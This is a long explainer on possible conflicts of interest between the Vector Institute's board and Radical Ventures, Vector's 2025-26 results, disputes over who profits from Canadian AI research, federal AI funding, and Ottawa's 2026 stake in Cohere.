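Governments pay for much of Vector's research. People who govern the institute may hear early which researchers are doing well and which are thinking of leaving, and an investor who knew this could contact them before anyone else. Rival funds would lose a chance to bid, and the researcher could lose more by selling a large share of a new company cheaply to the only investor who had asked.

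Of Radical's known deals, such knowledge would have been most useful for CentML, because Radical was the only investor in its first round and the founder was on Vector's faculty. Jacobs had been off Vector's board for about four years by then. Clark was still its chairman, but that overlap is not evidence that he passed on any information. The annual reports, policies and announcements of Vector, CIFAR and Radical discussed here do not show Radical getting preferential access to researchers. This is only mild reassurance, because such documents rarely record favours.

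There is also a good case for involving investors in Vector. Its code of conduct calls the adoption and commercialisation of AI "a key part of the Corporation's mandate". In 2019 it was already teaching researchers about contracts and intellectual property, and introducing them to entrepreneurs who could mentor them. A board with no experience of building or financing companies would have been poorly equipped to oversee that work. Clark's contacts had also brought in many of the sponsors.

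Jacobs was not an unusual choice for either board. Scott Bonham, another of Vector's founding directors, had co-founded the venture firm GGV Capital and now sits on CIFAR's board. CIFAR's chair, Irfhan Rawji, is a managing partner at Relay Ventures, an early-stage investor, according to CIFAR's *Board of Directors*. He also chairs the board of The Logic, which published Hemmadi's article on the framework. Chaviva Hosek, who joined Vector's board at the launch, had been president of CIFAR until 2012.

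Vector's code of conduct tells staff, faculty and volunteers to avoid "potential, apparent, and actual conflicts of interest" (Vector Institute, 2024). They must keep what they learn through Vector confidential, and they should not help outsiders deal with the institute in a way that gives anyone preferential treatment. They must also report violations, and penalties range up to dismissal. Vector's board first approved the code on 12 June 2017, when Jacobs was a director and in the month he started Radical, but the published wording dates from a November 2023 update. Vector still requires people with access to its premises to follow the code (Vector Institute, 2025).

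The word "apparent" matters because a chairman who is also a partner in a local AI investment firm creates an apparent conflict whether or not he acts on it. The code does not explain what such a person must do and leaves the details to a separate Board Conflict of Interest Policy, where any duty to disclose an interest or leave the room would belong.

The rule on helping outsiders also applies only to their dealings with Vector, so it wouldn't cover a venture firm's dealings with a professor whose company it invests in. A tip about the professor's plans would more likely break the confidentiality rule, but only if the information came through work at Vector. Neither rule is likely to cover a dinner conversation between old friends.

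Vector Institute's *Delegation of Authority Policy* (2026) lets the chair approve senior executive appointments and sign contracts of C$2.5 million or more, although other officers can do both as well. The chief executive signs agreements with industry sponsors, so TD's sponsorship does not need Clark's signature. The chief operating officer approves most other job offers. Any loan or guarantee must go to the full board, apart from help with relocating new faculty. Vector Institute's *Sponsorship of External Parties Policy* (2026) bars Vector from sponsoring another organisation if the arrangement would create a conflict of interest for either side. These rules make it hard for a chair to steer Vector's money towards a firm he works for, but they have less bearing on the information he hears.

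CIFAR's most sensitive decisions were about the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, the senior research posts that the national strategy pays for. Pekhimenko of CentML and Aspuru-Guzik of Intrepid Labs, both founders of companies in Radical's portfolio, hold chairs. Pekhimenko won a renewal in 2025-26. An award lasts five years, so his previous term probably began around 2020 or 2021, before CentML existed and quite possibly while Jacobs was a CIFAR director.

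CIFAR said in 2019 that the three institutes nominated candidates, and that an international committee of scientists reviewed them and made recommendations to CIFAR's board before a decision. A director who wanted to favour a researcher would therefore have had to influence the committee first.

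## What Canada has gained, and what critics dispute

Governments funded Vector to keep AI researchers in Canada and turn their work into successful companies. Jacobs says that those companies now exist, but that Canada lacks the money to keep them as they grow. Radical has used that argument to raise larger and larger funds. In October 2026, the federal government acted on a similar argument when it agreed to buy part of Cohere.

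### Radical's funds

| Year | Fund | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Seed fund | Small |
| 2019 | First fund with institutional investors | US$350 million |
| 2023 | Larger early-stage fund | US$550 million sought |
| 2024 | Growth fund | US$800 million |
| 2026 | Radical Breakouts Fund | Over US$1 billion pledged so far |

Jacobs told Hemmadi in 2023 that Radical owned large shares of several early successes and had invested as much in them as its 2019 fund could, so it created a separate "opportunity fund" to buy more. Radical moved into later-stage investing with its 2024 growth fund.

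Radical announced the Breakouts Fund on 15 September 2026, at an investment summit that Prime Minister Mark Carney held in Toronto. Scott (2026), in *Radical Ventures launches Canada’s largest AI fund with $1-billion USD first close*, reports that the first group of investors pledged "well over" US$1 billion, or about C$1.4 billion. Friesen (2026), in *Canadian institutions back AI’s expensive growth years*, describes the sum as commitments, which a venture firm normally collects only as it finds companies to invest in.

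The limited partners include four pension managers (CPP Investments, PSP Investments, the Healthcare of Ontario Pension Plan and OPTrust), as well as TD, BMO and CI Global Asset Management. CPP Investments, PSP Investments and TD also invested in the 2019 fund, and their decision to invest again is a fairly good sign that they like what Radical did with it. But those three and BMO made other promises to invest in Canada in the weeks before Carney's summit, so they may have had political as well as financial reasons.

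In its announcement, Radical Ventures (2026) called this the largest venture capital fund in Canadian history. Scott, more cautiously, puts the first close at about the size of a 2021 fund of just over US$1 billion from Georgian, the Toronto firm that also sponsors Vector. Radical has not published an exact figure, so its fund may already be larger. If it reaches the "multi-billion-dollar" size Radical is aiming for, it will be the largest by a wide margin.

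Late rounds are expensive even for a firm that invested early. In Jacobs's example, Radical owns 20 per cent of a company worth US$10 billion and would have to invest US$200 million to keep that share when the company raises US$1 billion. Sitting out the round would reduce Radical's share to about 18 per cent, a modest drop, but sitting out four such rounds would take it below 14 per cent. Other investors, often American ones, would make any profit on the new shares, though they might not make one because late investors pay higher prices.

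The Breakouts Fund is supposed to back 12 companies, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Investor Outlook* (2026). Twelve cheques of US$200 million come to US$2.4 billion, so Radical would need to at least double its first close to write them all.

### Does Canadian money keep companies in Canada?

In his statement for the launch, Jacobs said the best companies had gone to the United States to fund their most important years, and that much of the value had gone with them. He said Canada had lacked "capital at the scale required to keep them here as they grow".

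Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the federal industry department, found in its *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* (2025) that the foreign share of venture capital was 62 per cent in 2022-23. It also found that many Canadian AI firms sell their intellectual property or move abroad. American companies make most of the purchases.

Radical's own record supports the argument less well. By July 2023, half of its 74 deals were for companies headquartered in Canada and nearly as many were for American ones, according to PitchBook data that Hemmadi cites. The count predates Radical's two biggest funds, but the approach hasn't changed much. Jacobs told BNN Bloomberg that the firm was leading deals in Silicon Valley, London and New York as well as Canada. He has always been open about investing abroad, and told Hemmadi that Radical should be "the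 leading AI investor in the world".

When Radical makes money on an American company, Canadian pensioners benefit. That is worth having, but it doesn't keep a company in Toronto.

The evidence from the companies closest to Vector is also inconclusive. Nvidia bought CentML even though it had Canadian investors from the start. But CentML never reached the late stage Jacobs is talking about, so a bigger Canadian fund might have made a difference. Waabi and Cohere raised large sums in rounds led by American firms, and both stayed in Toronto. Urtasun and Gomez had chosen to live there, which probably mattered more than their investors' nationality.

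Growing companies also need more than money. One of BNN Bloomberg's takeaways from its interview with Jacobs was that Canada could be an earlier and more confident customer for its own technology companies.

### Vector's results in 2025-26

In its latest annual report, the Vector Institute counts 1,488 researchers, more than double the roughly 600 listed on its website in 2022. Most are students: 1,043 graduate researchers and 133 undergraduates. The rest are 119 postdoctoral fellows, 136 faculty affiliates and 57 faculty members. They presented 451 papers in leading conferences and journals during the year.

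Vector's chief executive, Glenda Crisp, puts most weight on a different figure, that 91 per cent of "Vector-trained AI graduates" build their careers in Ontario. "Vector-trained" overstates the institute's role, because it neither admits students nor grants degrees. The figure is for graduates of 28 Vector-recognised master's programmes at 13 universities. It covers only those who have found jobs, so it does not count someone who left Ontario for a doctorate.

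The complaint in 2017 was that new PhDs were leaving, and a figure for master's graduates can't show whether that has changed. The master's share is high, though, and was the same in the Vector Institute's report for the previous year. Ontario employers have hired 3,201 students from these programmes since 2018, so there are local jobs for them.

Vector lists 29 paying sponsors (nine platinum, 18 gold and two silver), down from 32 a year earlier. Another 19 bronze sponsors, including Cohere, contribute services instead of money. Twenty-two of the 29 have sponsored Vector since its founding nine years ago. Shopify, an original platinum sponsor and Canada's best-known technology company, is no longer on the list. The agreements that founding sponsors renewed in 2022 expire in 2027, when those sponsors will decide whether to renew again.

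FastLane, Vector's programme for start-ups, had 294 active companies in March 2026, 92 of them new that year. It gives them training, advice from researchers and help with hiring. One company, PAVE AI, had staff reading vehicle identification numbers and odometers manually. FastLane helped it build models to do this, and it was using them two months after the programme ended. Vector chose this example, and the annual report does not include a survival rate or total sales for the 294 companies.

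The wider figures for Ontario are mixed. Vector Institute's *Ontario AI snapshot 2025-26* (2026), which it produced with support from Deloitte Canada, covers the year to March 2026:

| Measure | 2025-26 | Change on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| New AI companies | 121 | up 73% |
| Venture capital and private investment | C$3.9 billion | up 50% |
| People whose jobs need AI skills | 71,167 | up 61% |
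| AI jobs created | 5,813 | down 66% |
| AI jobs retained | 23,305 | down 41% |
| Spending on AI research and development | C$796 million | down 23% |

Clark opened the annual report with the investment figure and wrote that investors had "reached a verdict". But Waabi probably accounts for most of the increase. It raised US$750 million (about C$1 billion) in January 2026, and investment across the province rose by C$1.3 billion. The annual report also gives the two job figures without saying that they fell, although Vector's summary of the snapshot, *Ontario's AI Ecosystem Snapshot 2025/2026* (2026), says technical roles declined.

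None of these numbers isolates Vector's effect. Even if the institute had never opened, more people would need AI skills at work in 2026. Crisp's claim that AI has already added C$100 billion to the Canadian economy doesn't isolate Vector's effect either. It comes from a study Vector commissioned from Deloitte, one of its gold sponsors. Deloitte estimated C$82 billion to C$100 billion over 2019 to 2024 for AI-related jobs across the country.

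### Who profits from the research

Jim Hinton, an intellectual property lawyer unrelated to Geoffrey Hinton, made the harshest criticism of Vector in 2022. He told Balakrishnan that it was "essentially a Canadian-funded skunkworks", or private development shop, for Uber, Google, Nvidia, Disney, Amazon, Huawei, Samsung and Mitsubishi. He had analysed the intellectual property filings of Vector's researchers since 2017 and concluded that, on this measure, the institute had done nothing for commercialisation. He wanted public money to go to young Canadian companies struggling to grow.

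Vector replied that its sponsors get no rights to anything invented there. It also said it had never had sponsorship agreements with many of the companies on his list, and that its agreement with Uber had ended when Uber closed its Canadian research operations. The current list of sponsors supports Vector on this point, since only Google and Nvidia appear on both lists. Eight of the 29 paying sponsors are foreign companies: Google, Nvidia, Accenture, Boehringer Ingelheim, Hitachi, KT, Roche and Unilever.

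However, the reply covers only inventions made at Vector, while Jim Hinton was looking at what Vector's researchers had filed. Some of those researchers also work for companies. Fidler, a Vector faculty member, is Nvidia's vice-president of AI research, and Geoffrey Hinton still worked for Google in 2022. What such researchers invent for their other employer presumably belongs to that employer, whatever Vector's contracts with sponsors say.

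Most of the research is also free for anyone to read. Elissa Strome, who ran the national strategy at CIFAR, defended this to Hemmadi in January 2022, saying the work was "equally available for everybody to make profits". This is true, but a published method is worth most to companies with the engineers and computers to use it quickly, and the biggest of those are American.

Louis Têtu, chief executive of the Quebec software company Coveo, had made a similar complaint in the same article. Canada was paying to train people, he said, and too much of the return was going to foreign firms. Garth Gibson, then Vector's chief executive, said people usually fought this debate with "buzzwords". He pointed out that 35 of Vector's 46 sponsors at the time were Canadian, and argued that the real problem was Canadian companies that "didn't know what to do with" a valuable resource. (His example of one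 that did know was TD, for buying Layer 6 from two of Vector's own founders.)

Clark more or less agreed with Gibson about the companies. Balakrishnan asked him how much Vector had helped them innovate, and he said, "We're not there yet. The companies aren't there yet." He thought the banks were doing better than the rest.

There has been some progress since. In Vector's survey for 2025-26, 75 per cent of Ontario companies said they could carry out their plans to sell or use AI, up five percentage points in a year. But only 52 per cent of AI-using firms have or are considering a company-wide AI strategy, a share that has hardly changed since 2020-21. ISED's evaluation is less encouraging. It reports that only 4.7 per cent of Canadian firms used AI in 2024, which ranked Canada 28th among OECD countries. The companies in Vector's survey were probably already more interested in AI than most.

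Jim Hinton's list of companies was careless, but his main complaint is better supported than Vector's reply. The official evaluation found the same leak of intellectual property that he and Têtu described. Inventors in Canada received 257 AI patents in 2025-26, up 6 per cent, according to the latest count, but that doesn't refute his complaint, because an inventor in Toronto may well work for a company in California. Vector has at least acted on part of the criticism by extending an agreement that gives its start-ups quicker access to patent advice and funding from Intellectual Property Ontario, a provincial agency.

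A count of patents filed at Vector, however, leaves out much of what Canada gained. For example, when Uber shut its Toronto laboratory, Urtasun and much of her team stayed and built Waabi.

### What Ottawa pays Vector now

Most of the federal sums cover Vector, Mila and Amii together, and they are amounts the government has committed, which may differ from what the institutes have received. ISED's *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy* page lists two main streams.

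The first funding stream helps businesses use AI. Each institute could get up to C$20 million over the five years to March 2026. Ottawa then added C$24 million for the three institutes over three years from 2025-26, or C$8 million a year, compared with up to C$12 million a year before. The second stream gives CIFAR C$208 million over the ten years to 2030-31 for research chairs and for research and training at the institutes.

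The institutes and CIFAR asked for much more, C$434 million in new money, according to *AI institutes pushed Ottawa for a $434M renewal of AI strategy* (Hemmadi, 2026). The Logic also reported a request for C$186 million to extend the research chairs to 2036, which Ottawa did not immediately grant.

The government's new AI strategy, published in June 2026, gave them roughly half. BetaKit's *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* puts the commitments at over C$200 million, including C$50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute. Another C$130 million is for turning research into products, partly by supporting founders building companies on research ideas. Ottawa will also pay for about 70 more research chairs, which CIFAR's *Statement on Canada’s National AI Strategy* (2026) says will bring the total to nearly 200.

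Vector also gets smaller federal grants of its own, including C$3.5 million for HealthSpark, which helps health care start-ups. The Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions* database lists a computing cluster that runs to 2028-29, and a second entry covers work with start-ups in energy, mobility, manufacturing and biotechnology.

The June strategy includes a new Venture Scientist Fund, which aims to raise US$100 million and back at least 55 start-ups that grow out of the three institutes. The institutes' partner in the fund is Inovia Capital, the firm that led Cohere's Series C. Radical will therefore have a competitor with an official connection to Vector, something Radical has never had.

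### Ottawa buys into Cohere

On 29 October 2026 Carney announced that the federal government would invest up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere. Scott (2026), in *Why Canada’s Cohere stake has struck a nerve*, calls it probably Ottawa's largest equity investment ever in a single private technology company. The full amount would be almost 13 times what the government put into the whole national AI strategy in 2017.

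The government will pay in stages and check Cohere's progress at each one. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026) says the company has promised to create at least 1,000 technical jobs in Canada and commit at least C$1.7 billion to computing there, both by 2030. Cohere must also keep its headquarters and incorporation in Canada, a condition officials evidently added because they did not trust Canadian money alone to keep the company there.

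Potter (2026) reports in *Ottawa's $1.6 billion stake in Cohere comes with a promise to stay* that the investment is part of a Series E round that Cohere says could reach C$7 billion. The German retail company Schwarz Group is leading the round, which values Cohere at C$35.7 billion, so C$1.6 billion should buy about 4 per cent. This is an estimate, because the state-owned company that negotiated the deal declined to disclose the terms to McIntyre (2026, *Conservatives challenge Ottawa to justify its $1.6B Cohere investment*).

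Adam Chambers, a Conservative MP, told McIntyre that he was glad for Cohere but did not see why the government had to own part of it. He argued that if the terms were good, private investors should have taken them up, and that Canada has very large pension plans. He asked, "So what's the gap the government was trying to fill in this case?"

The question is fair, particularly since some of those pension plans had pledged money to Radical's new fund for growing AI companies just six weeks earlier. Part of the answer is size. An investor with 10 per cent of Cohere would need C$700 million to keep its share in a C$7 billion round, which is half of what Radical had raised at its first close. But Schwarz, Nvidia and Bell were also investing, so private money was clearly available. The better case for the federal stake is that it bought promises about jobs and headquarters that an ordinary investor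 might not have asked for.

Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, makes roughly that case. *Why Canada invested in Cohere* (Soltys, 2026) describes the government's stake as part of a plan to stop companies from leaving or selling themselves abroad, as the chip makers Taalas and Tenstorrent did. Solomon has said that Cohere won't be the last company the government invests in. Lucy Hargreaves of the advocacy group Build Canada, whom Soltys quotes, objects that the government is starting to own, fund, buy from and regulate the same companies.

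MPs have already questioned Patrick Pichette, the government's digital transformation chief, about his ties to Cohere. He used to be a director of the company and once urged Ottawa to declare it a national champion. He told MPs that he had left Cohere's board when he took the government job and would stay out of government business involving the company, according to McIntyre (2026), in *MPs grill Patrick Pichette over his ties to Cohere*.

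Radical, Cohere's first investor, stands to gain from the deal whether or not it invests more, because public money that helps Cohere grow makes any shares Radical still holds more valuable. The pension funds behind Radical stand to gain too, so some Canadians already had an indirect stake in Cohere before the government bought one on behalf of the public.

Leslyn Lewis, the Conservative critic for AI, wants to know what happens if Cohere is sold or breaks its promises. Ottawa is investing in stages, so it can hold back later payments. It has not said what it could do once it has paid the full C$1.6 billion.
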